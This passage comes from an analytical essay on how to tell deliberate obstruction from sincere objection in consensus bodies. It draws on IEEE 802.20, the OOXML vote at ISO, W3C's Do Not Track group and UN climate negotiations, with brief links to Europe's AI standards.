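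A Rotterdam court held that the ISO method conflicts with the EU directive because it takes too little account of smokers blocking part of the filter. On appeal, a higher Dutch court referred further questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court's summary of its answer, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), states that the anti-smoking foundation that brought the case cannot rely on a different method to get cigarettes withdrawn, because it had access to the ISO standards. TabakNee's campaign article *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) concludes that only a change in European legislation is now likely to help. A weak AI test could be just as hard to remove once a law refers to it.

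### Does commercial conflict slow committees down?

Researchers will never see the internal files of most companies, but they can compare large numbers of drafts. Simcoe did this in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards and keeps its drafts and mailing lists public. Private-sector participants grew from about half of the IETF in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001, and Simcoe wanted to know whether this had slowed its decisions.

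He measured commercial conflict with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a working group's mailing list that belonged to dot-com or dot-net organisations in the year before a draft arrived. A high percentage suggests that the standard will affect real products, so companies have more to fight over.

Commercial subjects might also be technically harder, which would slow a group even if nobody fought. To allow for this, Simcoe used a second type of IETF document as a comparison. Informational and experimental papers go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to block one. Anything that slows a group's work in general should delay these papers as well. In simplified form, he estimated:

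days to consensus = *α* × *S* + *β* × *C* + *τ* × (*S* × *C*) + other factors

Here *S* is 1 for a proposed standard and 0 for a comparison paper, and *C* is the commercial percentage. The term *β* measures how delay varies with *C* for both types of document, and *τ* is the additional effect on standards.

His main estimate of *τ*, from 773 standards and 393 comparison papers, was 7.8 days for each percentage point of commercial share. That share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly 234 extra days for a typical standard. The average standard took 774 days. Other versions of the calculation gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point, so the added delay might be from about 160 to 370 days.

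Simcoe's study is good evidence that commercial conflict slows committees, but it doesn't show bad faith. In his model, every company wants a standard and they disagree only about which one, which is enough to cause excessive delay. Some of the delay is useful, because the technology improves while they argue. His data record who was on a mailing list but not what each member was trying to do. A company may object at length because a draft would break equipment its customers already use, and a committee ought to hear that objection.

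Standards with academic or non-profit authors took an extra three to six months, which at first sight fits particularly badly with the idea that companies obstruct standards. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or less willing to make concessions. Companies may instead have stalled proposals from outsiders, but the figures cannot show which explanation is right.

Delay alone therefore can't settle the dispute over why Europe's AI standards are late. A similar study of AI committees would need records as open as the IETF's and a set of comparable documents that nobody had much reason to fight over.

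### When the objector is right

In the tobacco case, some signs of obstruction would have pointed to the wrong people. Judged by timing alone, the British standards body's proposals looked more like obstruction than anything the tobacco companies were doing, because it sent in a number of them about the smoking methods shortly before TC 126 met in October 1996. Government laboratories were also eager to have a say at the meeting. According to its minutes, CORESTA treated the proposals and the laboratories' interest as a problem to manage. For roll-your-own cigarettes, the suggested solution was to invite outside laboratories only after CORESTA had settled the methods.

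A majority that calls a critic a spoiler can avoid answering the criticism. In the invented example, a committee that ignored everyone who sent a late batch of comments would be ignoring an honest objector 82% of the time. This is a serious risk for safety standards, where an engineer who finds a flaw in a test may rightly try to hold up the text. The engineer wants a better standard and will stop objecting once the committee fixes the flaw.

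People who allege obstruction can have interests of their own and still be right. Philip Morris's complaint about Barclay helped Philip Morris, and it was also correct about the measurement. HIFA's *Tobacco industry targets WHO FCTC COP and MOP negotiations* (2025) reproduces a statement in which the secretariat of the WHO's tobacco treaty warned of "a deliberate strategy to try to derail consensus" and accused the industry of trying to place sympathetic people in national delegations. The industry's history makes this plausible, but a warning this broad could be used against any delegate who opposes a measure, including one whose country has many tobacco farmers.

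Members accused of obstruction should also be able to reply. *Tobacco Control* declined to publish Baker's answer to Shatenstein, according to an *Editorial* in the journal that printed it instead. The German cigarette industry's association sponsored that journal. Baker had an obvious interest in the dispute, but without his account of the Federal Trade Commission's role, readers could easily have concluded that the industry invented the test.

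Committees can usually deal with an objection without deciding why the member raised it. They can change the text if the objection is sound, or reject it and give reasons if it isn't. Motive matters more when the same member keeps causing delays, or when a government has to decide how far to trust the finished standard.

### Questions to ask about any case

- What did the member do, and do minutes, ballots or drafts confirm it?
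- Did the text become weaker or later as a result, or would that have happened anyway?
- How much did the member stand to gain, and what do its accusers stand to gain?
- Does the member behave elsewhere as if its stated reasons were true?
- When the committee fixed the problem, did the member drop its objection or find another?
- Would an honest company in the same position probably have done the same thing?
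- If there is direct evidence of intent, who wrote or said it, who selected it, and how has the member replied?

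## What happened in disputed committees at the IEEE, ISO and the World Wide Web Consortium?

Committees outside AI have left enough ballots, letters and appeal rulings to study these questions in real disputes. At the IEEE and ISO, companies fought over whose technology would become the standard. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, advertisers and privacy groups fought over a rule that would have restricted the advertisers' business. Of these disputes, the W3C's is therefore the most like a fight over an AI safety standard.

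### Mobile broadband at the IEEE

The IEEE's 802.20 working group wanted a standard for wireless internet access that would work in vehicles moving at up to 250 km/h. Its members quarrelled from the start. After they elected their first officers in March 2003, the committee that supervised them refused to confirm the result without giving reasons. An IEEE Computer Society appeals panel found nothing wrong with the election, said the refusal appeared arbitrary and sent the decision back to the committee.

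A start-up called Flarion hoped its Flash-OFDM technology would become the IEEE 802.20 standard within 12 to 18 months. According to Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard*, a trade-press report, several vendors, including the chipmaker Qualcomm, saw Flash-OFDM as a competitive threat and slowed the work considerably. Qualcomm then bought Flarion, submitted a different design of its own in October 2005 and pressed for a finished standard by the end of 2006. By then it held an estimated two-thirds to three-quarters of the group's votes.

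If that account is right, Qualcomm slowed the standard while a rival was ahead and hurried it once its own design was ahead. It would be a good example of a member whose interest in speed depends on who is ahead. But the evidence that Qualcomm slowed the work is thin, because the report doesn't describe what it did to slow it.

On the last afternoon of a meeting in September 2005, the chair of the IEEE 802.20 group, Jerry Upton, introduced a new version of its rules for choosing a technology. Members approved it within hours by 25 votes to 1. The new rules required the group to start eliminating proposals at the first session that considered any. They also raised the support a proposal needed to survive from 25% to 35%, according to *Critical Failures the IEEE 802.20 Technology Selection Process Document*, a complaint by Motorola representatives (Jette, Oprescu-Surcobe and colleagues, 2006).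 Companies had about five weeks to submit a complete proposal, and only Qualcomm and the Japanese company Kyocera did so. One of Qualcomm's proposals ran to 915 pages. By January 2006 the group had narrowed the choice to a joint proposal from the two companies.

Three Motorola representatives appealed. In April 2006 a three-member panel rejected two of their three complaints but agreed with the third, that the chair had improperly shortened the timetable. The group's rules required members to have the document for four hours of meeting time before the vote. Upton also told the panel that the text had not changed significantly, but a comparison of the versions showed that it had. A majority of the panel concluded that members had voted on misleading information and that Upton had probably misled them knowingly.

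Upton disputed this in his appeal to the IEEE (2006), arguing that the first panel had misread the evidence and rewarded people who had not done their work. A second panel, appointed by the IEEE's Standards Board, agreed with the first that members had not cast an informed vote. According to its decision (IEEE, 2006), the first panel had split over intent. A minority thought the appellants had to prove an intent to deceive, while the majority thought the lack of openness was enough to taint the vote, whatever the chair had intended.

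It is less clear whether the hidden change affected the result. In November 2005, members voted 49 to 18 against giving companies more time. The first panel thought an informed vote on the new timetable might have fallen short of 75%, but a rehearing set the threshold at 50%, which the November majority would easily have cleared. But 67 people voted in November and only 26 in September. If Qualcomm recruited many of the extra voters, the November result is weak evidence of what the original members would have done had they known.

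#### The objectors' own motives

Motorola and Intel, which also appealed, backed WiMAX, a competing technology that a neighbouring IEEE group was standardising. RCR Wireless' *Qualcomm, Intel trade barbs over 802.20 suspension* reports that a Qualcomm executive called Intel's appeals stalling, or even hijacking.

Some of Motorola's conduct fits that description. Its representatives had asked for six months to prepare proposals. At the hearing in March 2006, more than five months after the call for proposals, they said a hurricane in Florida had kept their main author from meeting the deadline. They had then made a "business decision" not to work on a submission while they waited for the ruling. The panel held this against them and refused to restart the whole process. In November, Jette and colleagues said they had withheld the proposal because they didn't expect fair treatment and were concerned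 about the IEEE's copyright rules. Both explanations could be true, but a company that badly wanted a better 802.20 standard would probably have kept working on its proposal.

Still, Motorola was right about the vote, whatever it hoped to gain. Intel's appeal was weaker. Two Intel engineers asked for the first ballot on the draft to be cancelled, relying entirely on one clause in the group's rules. In August 2006 an IEEE panel decided that the clause applied only to drafts from smaller task groups and denied the appeal (IEEE, 2006).

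Both camps may also have sent people to vote. In January 2006 an Intel engineer alleged that 20 or more consultants had voted improperly as a bloc, according to the timeline in Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale*. Upton disclosed in June that he was a consultant for Qualcomm. Meanwhile, members of the WiMAX group began to attend 802.20 meetings "in droves". In 2005 their companies had mostly sent one representative each.

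The IEEE later required everyone taking part to name whoever was paying for or sponsoring their participation. IEEE's *802.20 Declarations of Affiliation* lists about 195 people, including 23 Qualcomm employees and ten outsiders, Upton among them, who named Qualcomm as an affiliation. Together they make up about 17% of the list, but this neither confirms nor refutes the two-thirds estimate, because the list is undated, includes people who arrived after the fight began, and doesn't show who could vote earlier. Samsung had about 25 people and Intel 13. The list does show that some consultants who did not work for Qualcomm were there with its support.

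#### Suspension and a late standard

In May 2006 Steve Mills, who chaired the IEEE's Standards Board, told members he was concerned that their disclosures of affiliation seemed "materially incomplete" and that the group had "become dominated", though he named no company (Mills, 2006). On 8 June the board suspended the group until October. *Status of 802.20* (Mills, 2006) attributes the suspension to the series of appeals and to a preliminary investigation that had found a lack of transparency, possible dominance and other irregularities. The suspension cancelled the July meeting at which members were due to vote again on the disputed rules.

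In September the board replaced all the group's officers and dissolved its ballot groups, according to RCR Wireless' *20 working group officers dismissed after in-fighting about standard*. It also told members of the supervising committee to look for dominance, which IEEE's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* says included "deliberately blocking the development of a standard" as well as forcing one through. Seven members of that committee took no further part in decisions about 802.20 because they had conflicts of interest or withdrew voluntarily.

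The argument continued under the new officers. In January 2007 members backed a revised work plan by 48 votes to 8 in a straw poll, on a motion from Upton, the former chair. Concerns about dominance remained, and in July the supervising committee gave each company or other organisation a single vote. Members then voted unanimously to send the draft to ballot, according to Microwave Journal's *IEEE modifies balloting procedures in IEEE 802.20*. The IEEE approved the standard in 2008, but few companies used it.

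The delay came at a bad time for Qualcomm. In August 2006, while the group was suspended, the US carrier Sprint Nextel chose WiMAX and expected to spend about $2.5 billion on it over the next two years. The decision illustrates why a few months could matter so much to both sides. But Sprint might well have chosen WiMAX anyway, and the timing doesn't show that Intel or Motorola appealed in order to win the contract. The case is of little help in understanding dilution, because the companies were fighting over which technology to adopt, not how demanding the standard should be.

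A smaller IEEE group, 802.15.3a, had deadlocked without any comparable scandal. It was choosing a short-range, high-speed radio technology, and two industry alliances backed incompatible designs. Neither could get the 75% of the vote it needed, and the members gave up in January 2006, after about three years. The group failed without a spoiler, in a war of attrition like the one Farrell and Simcoe describe, except that neither side conceded.

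### Office Open XML at ISO

Ecma International, an industry association, submitted Microsoft's document format to ISO in December 2006 through a "fast track" for standards that industry bodies have already finished. National standards bodies had until 2 September 2007 to vote on the specification, which was more than 6,000 pages long. In Sweden, organisations could pay about $2,500 to join the committee that decided the country's vote.

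Twenty-three of the Swedish committee's members joined shortly before it met, some only the day before, according to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain*. The committee then approved the OOXML format by 25 votes to 6, with three abstentions. The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* says that many people had thought OOXML's defeat was certain. If all 23 newcomers voted yes, the established members opposed the format by six to two. The actual split is uncertain because some latecomers, such as Google, opposed it.

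In *Open XML*, a blog post about the Swedish vote, Microsoft acknowledged that its local team had encouraged partners to join. It also said that one employee had emailed two partners to ask them to take part. The employee told them they would have to pay the fee themselves, but mentioned marketing activities and extra support. The employee withdrew the message within hours, and Microsoft told the Swedish standards institute about it. Microsoft said the offer had breached its policy but had not affected the vote. It added that IBM, which opposed the format, had called many of the same companies and urged them to join and vote no.

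According to BetaNews, another Microsoft manager told a reporter that the offer had included money, so the company's accounts may not agree. The email is good evidence that one employee tried to reward people for joining, but it doesn't show that senior managers approved of this or that the other newcomers received a similar offer. Both companies were trying to change who voted, whether or not either of those things is true.

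The Swedish institute annulled the result because one company had voted twice, according to *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007). Joining late had broken no rule. There was no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained, and Edge thinks it would otherwise have voted no. The recruiting therefore did not win Sweden's approval, but it may have removed one vote against the format.

The format failed both of ISO's tests in the September ballot, and a yes vote from Sweden could not have closed the gap among the participating countries. After the Geneva meeting on the comments, countries had 30 days to reconsider their votes, and the format then passed both tests.

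| | Needed to pass | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes votes, participating countries | At least two-thirds | 53% | 75% |
| No votes, all countries | No more than 25% | 26% | 14% |

ISO attributed the change to the revisions agreed after the first ballot. Some countries may well have got the corrections they wanted, but both sides had also lobbied heavily, and the percentages cannot be used to distinguish those countries from any that gave way to lobbying.

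There was a similar rush among countries, with eleven national bodies upgrading from observer to full participating membership in the two weeks before the ballot closed. Nine of them voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. Edge found this suspicious but acknowledged that Microsoft's part in it was speculative. Most of these countries approved the text without comments, so they were trying to get it adopted quickly rather than to dilute it.

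### How the new members stalled other work

The newcomers caused their longest delay by not responding to ballots. Many national bodies had also joined SC 34, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for document formats, as participating members. SC 34 was working on several other standards, and under the rules at the time a ballot automatically failed if more than half of the participating members did not respond, even to abstain. Each new member that did not respond therefore made it harder for the others to pass anything.

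*OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (Updegrove, 2007) reproduces the increasingly desperate weekly messages of Ken Holman, who ran the subcommittee's secretariat. In late August, Holman welcomed five new participating members and reminded everyone that they had to vote in all ballots. By 30 September, only seven of the 38 members had replied to a ballot for which he was seeking 20 replies. He warned that work would "grind to a halt" and asked members with no further interest to become observers. The standards blogger Andy Updegrove had heard that about 90% of ballots used to get enough replies.

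The consequences reached standards that had nothing to do with Microsoft. Martin Bryan, who led one of SC 34's working groups, complained in November that his group had to repeat ballots on standards that should already have been finished. The repeated ballots would also make the group appear to be at fault for missing ISO's deadlines. In his *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1/SC34/WG1* (Bryan, 2007), he wrote that half of the current members and about two-thirds of the new ones ignored ballots. He suggested that his successor consider moving the group's unfinished work to OASIS, another standards organisation, which could approve it in less than a year.

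However, the newest members were only part of the problem. One failed ballot was on whether SC 34 should establish a formal link with an outside group of experts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 870* (2007) lists 32 participating members, of whom only eight replied. Japan and Norway, both longer-standing members, were among those that did not. Eight replies would have been enough only in a committee of 16 or fewer, so the ballot would still have failed without the last few newcomers.

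Rick Jelliffe, a document-format specialist, made a similar objection in the comments on Updegrove's *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due* (2007). He counted 21 national bodies that had joined since mid-2006, leaving out the eight most recent arrivals that Updegrove had criticised. Eleven of them had never answered an ordinary ballot on a draft. On Microsoft's format, those eleven had split five for, five against and one abstaining. Jelliffe blamed members on both sides who cared only about the contest between Microsoft's format and its rival, OpenDocument, which ISO had already approved.

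Updegrove had already looked at only the eleven countries that upgraded just before the ballot. Seven of them had voted for Microsoft's format and then failed to answer the later ballot he examined. This supports his claim that they had joined for a single vote, but Jelliffe's figures show that failing to answer ballots was an older and more widespread habit. Bryan's estimate fits both findings, since it suggests that new members were worse at answering than old ones, but not by a huge margin.

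Nobody has produced evidence that any country or company meant to stall SC 34. Microsoft had little obvious reason to do so, and countries that joined for one vote had lost interest. But packing the committee to speed up one standard still delayed several others. Someone who wanted to stall a committee could do so by recruiting members who never vote, and this would leave almost no evidence, because there would be no comments or amendments to examine.

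The stall eased after the secretariat reissued the ballot on the outside group. Enough members replied, and SC 34 approved the link in November 2007, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 907* (2007). ISO's current rule against inactive members would catch the most obvious cases, but only after they had delayed the committee.

### Do Not Track at the World Wide Web Consortium

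Do Not Track is a signal that a browser sends to websites to indicate that the user does not want companies to track their browsing. Microsoft and Apple added it to their browsers in early 2011, and Google followed in late 2012, according to LWN, a technology news site. It works only if websites and advertising companies choose to honour it, because the signal itself blocks nothing, and somebody has to decide what honouring it involves.

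W3C set up its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011 to standardise Do Not Track. One document would define the signal, and another would set out what a site had to do on receiving it. The advertising side included Yahoo, several trade associations and the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which ran the industry's own opt-out programme. Privacy and consumer groups, including the Center for Digital Democracy and Consumer Watchdog, were on the other side, along with Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate at Stanford. Browser makers also took part. The second document's editors had at various times come from Google and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019, *Tracking Compliance and Scope*).

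#### The fight over definitions

The group could not agree on what "tracking" meant, and the definition would determine which data companies had to stop collecting. Members also disagreed about how long sites could keep data, whether they could use unique identifiers to recognise a browser, and what harm the standard was supposed to prevent. Another dispute concerned default settings. Advertisers wanted to know whether they could ignore the signal if a browser turned it on for everyone, since they could argue that it no longer expressed the user's choice.

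In the summer of 2013, the DAA proposed its own text. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), a law firm's update, summarises the proposal. Companies would have faced limits on keeping the exact web addresses a person had visited, but could have continued to collect and use general information about their presumed interests, such as "interested in travel". Many users who turned on the Do Not Track setting would have been surprised to learn that advertisers could still build such a profile.

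The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) openly proposed text that would have diluted the draft the group's co-chairs preferred. It argued that its proposals were consistent with recommendations from the US administration and a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The co-chairs rejected the text in July and kept the existing draft as the basis for further work.

Few were satisfied with that draft. The Network Advertising Initiative, an industry association, said most of those affected could not implement or adopt it, while the Center for Digital Democracy wanted it "seriously strengthened". At least 23 issues remained formally open.

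#### Who left, and whom they blamed

Mayer resigned at the end of July 2013. Chester (2013), of the Center for Digital Democracy, quoted his resignation letter in full in a reply thanking him. Mayer wrote that in a little over two years the group had held ten in-person meetings and 78 conference calls and exchanged 7,148 emails. Its deadline for a nearly final text had slipped from January 2012 to April, June and October of that year, and then to July 2013, which it had also missed. Mayer called the DAA's proposal radical and said it would do little for privacy, but he also blamed the chairs for having no clear rules for reaching a decision and for setting aside the July deadline on their own authority.

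The DAA left in September. Its director, Mastria (2013), complained that the group still had not defined tracking or the harm it was meant to prevent. Peter Swire, a law professor, had joined as co-chair in late 2012 and had since left. Mastria accused him of rejecting the DAA's efforts "out of hand" and abandoning W3C's normal procedure. He cited Mayer's criticism of the process as support, although Mayer wanted a much stricter standard than the DAA did.

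Swire (2013) replied the same day that he had met the leaders of every DAA member and that the group had spent far more time on the DAA's text than on any other proposed change. Consumer advocates had repeatedly complained about how much of the discussion went to DAA proposals. The co-chairs had explained their July decision in about 40 pages. Swire remarked that people who lose on substance often blame the procedure, but conceded that he could have handled some of the procedure better.

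Each side could cite this record to accuse the other of obstruction. The Center for Digital Democracy argued in *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* that the group would have finished a year earlier if the big advertising companies had wanted real privacy protection. Advertisers had a reason to prefer delay, since they could keep tracking people while the group argued. The time spent on their proposals also shows how a member can take up a committee's time without breaking a rule.

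Swire's letter gives some reason to doubt that the DAA was only stalling. He had just read a public attack on his own conduct, so he had little motive to flatter the DAA. Yet he described months of hard work together and intensive negotiations before a meeting in May 2013, and said that the DAA's own general counsel had presented the resulting framework to the group. This is consistent with honest bargaining, though a participant that only wanted to waste time could do the same. No internal document in the public dispute settles which it was. Swire's explanation was that the two sides wanted such different things that no standard could have won active support from both.

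The group's leaders contributed to the delay by refusing to end its work. Mayer had said in June that there must come a time to "agree to disagree". According to AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer to Do Not Track Working Group I Quit*, a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, also criticised the group for avoiding a decision on whether to continue, and said there was no shame in recognising that consensus was impossible. Missing a deadline had no consequence, so members who benefited from the deadlock had no reason to end it.

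#### A finished text that few companies used

W3C kept the group going after the DAA left, and the group made slow progress. Consumer Watchdog quotes a Microsoft lawyer who encouraged it to continue. Some of the other advertising associations said they would stay, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*, so the DAA's departure is only a rough test of how much its presence had mattered. In August 2015 the document defining the signal, largely complete in 2013, became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites developers to try out a specification. The document on what sites had to do reached the same stage in April 2016.

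But the advertisers did not need to win votes, because the standard was voluntary. Several of their associations had warned in 2013 that the industry would not adopt the June draft. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), but most companies that received it had no duty to act on it. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because, according to its closing notice (Jia 2019), adoption had not proceeded. It published the specification as a Note, which lacks the standing of a W3C standard. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* says that too few systems had implemented the full specification to justify advancing it further.

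The associations that warned about adoption represented the companies that would decide whether those warnings came true, which gave the associations more influence than a vote could have. The warnings may still have been honest. If the group had accepted the DAA's weaker text, companies might have followed the standard, but it would have let them continue much of the tracking that users thought they had turned off.

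## What do climate negotiations show about obstruction under consensus?

W3C could close its deadlocked group, but governments have no such easy way out of the UN climate talks. Nearly 200 countries belong to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty signed in 1992, and they meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). They take almost all important decisions by consensus, which gives a determined member far more power than it would have at ISO or the IEEE.

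### The voting rule that countries never adopted

The climate talks were not designed to require consensus on every substantive decision. Officials drafted rules of procedure for the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, and draft rule 42 called for consensus but allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes this as routine for a UN treaty. But Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters rejected any voting on matters of substance. Lobbyists with links to US fossil-fuel and car companies advised them and openly passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates during meetings. The chair eventually banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

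The treaty requires countries to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so the oil exporters could block any voting rule that would take away their veto. Disagreement among other countries made this easier. The United States and France wanted consensus for decisions about money, while developing countries wanted to vote on them. The oil exporters then proposed deciding everything, including money, by a three-quarters majority, which the donor countries were certain to refuse.

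The first COP decided to apply the draft rules without rule 42 (UNFCCC, 1997), and countries have done so ever since. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the treaty itself, which takes only a three-quarters majority. Too few countries supported the proposal, and the parties have not discussed it since 2018.

In climate negotiations, chairs usually take consensus to mean that nobody has stated an objection. This is stricter than ISO's definition, which does not let a lone objector stop the work. For example, in a 1996 show of hands, more than 100 countries supported a sentence calling for urgent action based on a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, while 11 countries, most of them oil exporters, objected (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023, *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism*). The sentence was removed,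 much as Underdal's law would predict.

Countries still adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015 without a voting rule. In practice, though, not every country has the same veto. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025) points out that poor countries send small delegations that struggle to cover parallel meetings. Talks that run through the night also favour countries with enough people to take turns.

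### How Saudi Arabia has slowed the talks

In *Striving for No*, Depledge (2008) offered Saudi Arabia as a counterexample to the common assumption in international relations scholarship that negotiators want an agreement. She called its behaviour systematic obstructionism, meaning "the sustained and aggressive use of obstructionist tactics over time", aimed at the negotiations as a whole and not just at one or two issues. Her definition requires persistence and breadth because most countries block something occasionally.

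In *Where You Stand Depends on What You Sell* (2019), Morten Flisnes found 45 acts of Saudi obstruction between 2012 and 2018 in reports of open meetings. Most involved holding up one subject to gain leverage on another, postponing decisions, objecting to procedure or repeating the same point. The count leaves out closed meetings and anything Saudi Arabia did through a coalition, so it is probably too low. It also covers only one country, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary delegation does the same things.

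**Agenda disputes** are the simplest tactic. Saudi delegates have objected that meetings ran late or overlapped, that translations were missing, or that a subject could not be discussed because it was not on the agenda. At the 2021 COP in Glasgow, they tried the last argument against the summit's main decision. If countries cannot agree on whether to include an item, the chair may propose dropping it or moving it to the next session, according to the official guide for chairs (UNFCCC, 2017). Under draft rule 16, items that countries discuss but do not finish also move to the next session automatically. In June 2026 this happened to the text on a global goal for adapting to climate change, as Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* explains, and negotiators had to wait until November to resume. A country that holds out can therefore keep delaying an item, though it rarely gets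 the item dropped for good.

**Linked demands** do more damage. Countries that suffer most from floods and drought want money to adapt. Saudi Arabia has insisted that talks on adaptation move in step with talks on "response measures", the UN's term for the harm that climate policies may do to economies such as Saudi Arabia's. Donors do not want to compensate oil exporters for lost sales, so the money for adaptation has come more slowly. Depledge and her co-authors cite research that ranks response measures as the fourth most discussed substantive issue in the talks, ahead of adaptation and science.

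Saudi Arabia has also **challenged scientific summaries**. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. Saudi delegates spoke 390 times during the approval of the four main summaries in the panel's latest assessment, finished in 2023, according to *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism*. They got every reference to fossil-fuel emissions removed from the summary on physical science, arguing that this part of the panel should consider emissions but not their sources. Elsewhere they had "unabated" added before "fossil fuel", which leaves room for continued burning if companies capture the carbon. India, the United States and China also spoke often, so the changes in wording are better evidence of dilution than the number of times delegates spoke. Anyone can check those changes by comparing the drafts.

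### Is it obstruction or self-defence?

Saudi Arabia has plain reasons to resist, since about half its economic output and 70% of its export income come from oil and gas. *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar* (Luomi, 2009) describes four long-standing aims: protecting oil revenue, getting compensation for the effects of climate policy, avoiding commitments, and acquiring technology and the means to adapt. The government's latest climate plan makes its ambition depend on continued fossil-fuel exports, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Saudi Arabia*. The UNFCCC also directs countries to take account of economies that rely heavily on fossil fuels, so a Saudi delegate who raises response measures is raising an issue the treaty covers.

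The Saudi government does not accept that it obstructs climate negotiations. Its written statement to the International Court of Justice (Saudi Arabia, 2024) has a chapter on the kingdom's "constructive approach" to climate change. But its delegates have said openly what they will refuse. At the 2024 COP in Baku, one said that the Arab Group of countries "will not accept any text that targets specific sectors, including fossil fuels" (The Japan Times, 2024). That public statement is enough to establish that Saudi Arabia wanted to dilute the text.

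It is harder to show that Saudi Arabia wants to slow the negotiations as a whole. Depledge and colleagues infer this from its conduct. They note that it joined the UNFCCC at the last moment that still allowed it to take part in the first COP, and ratified the Paris Agreement the day before it came into force. Long-time observers also described procedural objections that seemed to appear whenever they would block progress. The strongest evidence is that Saudi delegates tend to stay quiet when other disputes, such as those between the United States and China, are already slowing the talks, because delegates concerned only with procedure would probably object then too.

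However, a delegation may keep quiet because someone else is making its argument. The observation also rests on impressions, since nobody seems to have counted how often delegations stay silent. *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* takes a side, calling for sanctions against repeat blockers and supporting lawsuits to put pressure on Riyadh. Even so, the financial motive, the thirty-year pattern and the open refusals all suggest obstruction, and together they make a stronger case than the evidence against Qualcomm at the IEEE or the advertisers at W3C. As Flisnes put it, "the more they postpone, the more they earn", and a member that earns from delay has no reason to concede when a committee is deadlocked.

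Saudi Arabia is probably not what Stedman called a total spoiler, a party that will settle only for everything it wants. It accepted the Paris Agreement, and in 2023 it agreed with the other countries to transition away from fossil fuels, though it has since tried to reverse that commitment.

Other countries also obstruct. The United States did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, but it attended the protocol's meetings and sometimes blocked progress there. For years the United States, the European Union and Australia resisted giving adaptation a separate place on the agenda. De Pryck and colleagues add that deliberate obstruction explains only part of the world's slow response. Some objections that look obstructive are arguments about fairness, such as India's case that rich countries should cut emissions first.

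A list of tactics is not enough to tell obstruction from sincere objection. In 2025 the Climate Social Science Network, an association of researchers, published a typology of 14 ways to obstruct climate talks (CSSN, 2025). One of them, as Mongabay India (2025) describes it, is to insist on a flawless policy before doing anything. A small island state that rejects a deal because it is too weak could easily fit that description.

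### Declaring agreement over objections

Because nobody has defined consensus precisely, a chair can sometimes declare it while a country is still objecting. Chairs have done this in some years and yielded to the objecting country in others.

| COP | Who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries | No formal adoption |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | Chair declared agreement |
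| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with Belarus and Ukraine | Chair declared agreement |
| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua asked to speak | Chair declared agreement |
| Katowice, 2018 | United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait | Countries did not "welcome" an IPCC report |
| Glasgow, 2021 | Mainly China, India and South Africa | Coal "phaseout" became "phase down" |

Countries can use the power to override objections against a member that wants a stronger agreement, as they did against Bolivia at Cancún. Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, said the text would allow 4°C of warming, according to Climate Action, a news site. He argued that consensus required the absence of any explicit objection. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, answered that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one delegation a veto. The US envoy, Todd Stern, agreed, saying the usual practice was "general agreement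 rather than consensus", as Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, reported. Bolivia threatened to go to court, but the agreement stood. Depledge notes that countries had earlier adopted the UNFCCC itself, and then the 1995 mandate for the Kyoto negotiations, over the objections of a handful of members, mostly oil exporters.

Two years later in Doha, the chair gaveled through a second round of targets under the Kyoto Protocol, ignoring Russia's obvious request to speak. Russia retaliated at the next session, in Bonn in June 2013. With Belarus and Ukraine, it demanded that the body overseeing how countries carry out the treaty add an agenda item on how countries take decisions. Other countries agreed that the subject mattered but did not want it on that body's agenda. By 11 June the body's chair was lamenting the loss of eight working days, according to Earth Negotiations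 Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 June 2013* (2013). He offered a compromise, which the three countries refused. The developing countries' group asked him to gavel it through anyway, as Third World Network recounts, but he declined. The body did no substantive work in the two-week session, which was supposed to include talks on aid for countries hit by climate disasters.

That did harm, mostly to countries outside the dispute. But the harm was fairly small compared with the result in Doha, since the protocol's second round went ahead and the later discussions about decision-making soon became a formality. Overruling Russia did not bind it to anything, however. Russia took no part in the second round of targets, and no chair could have forced it to.

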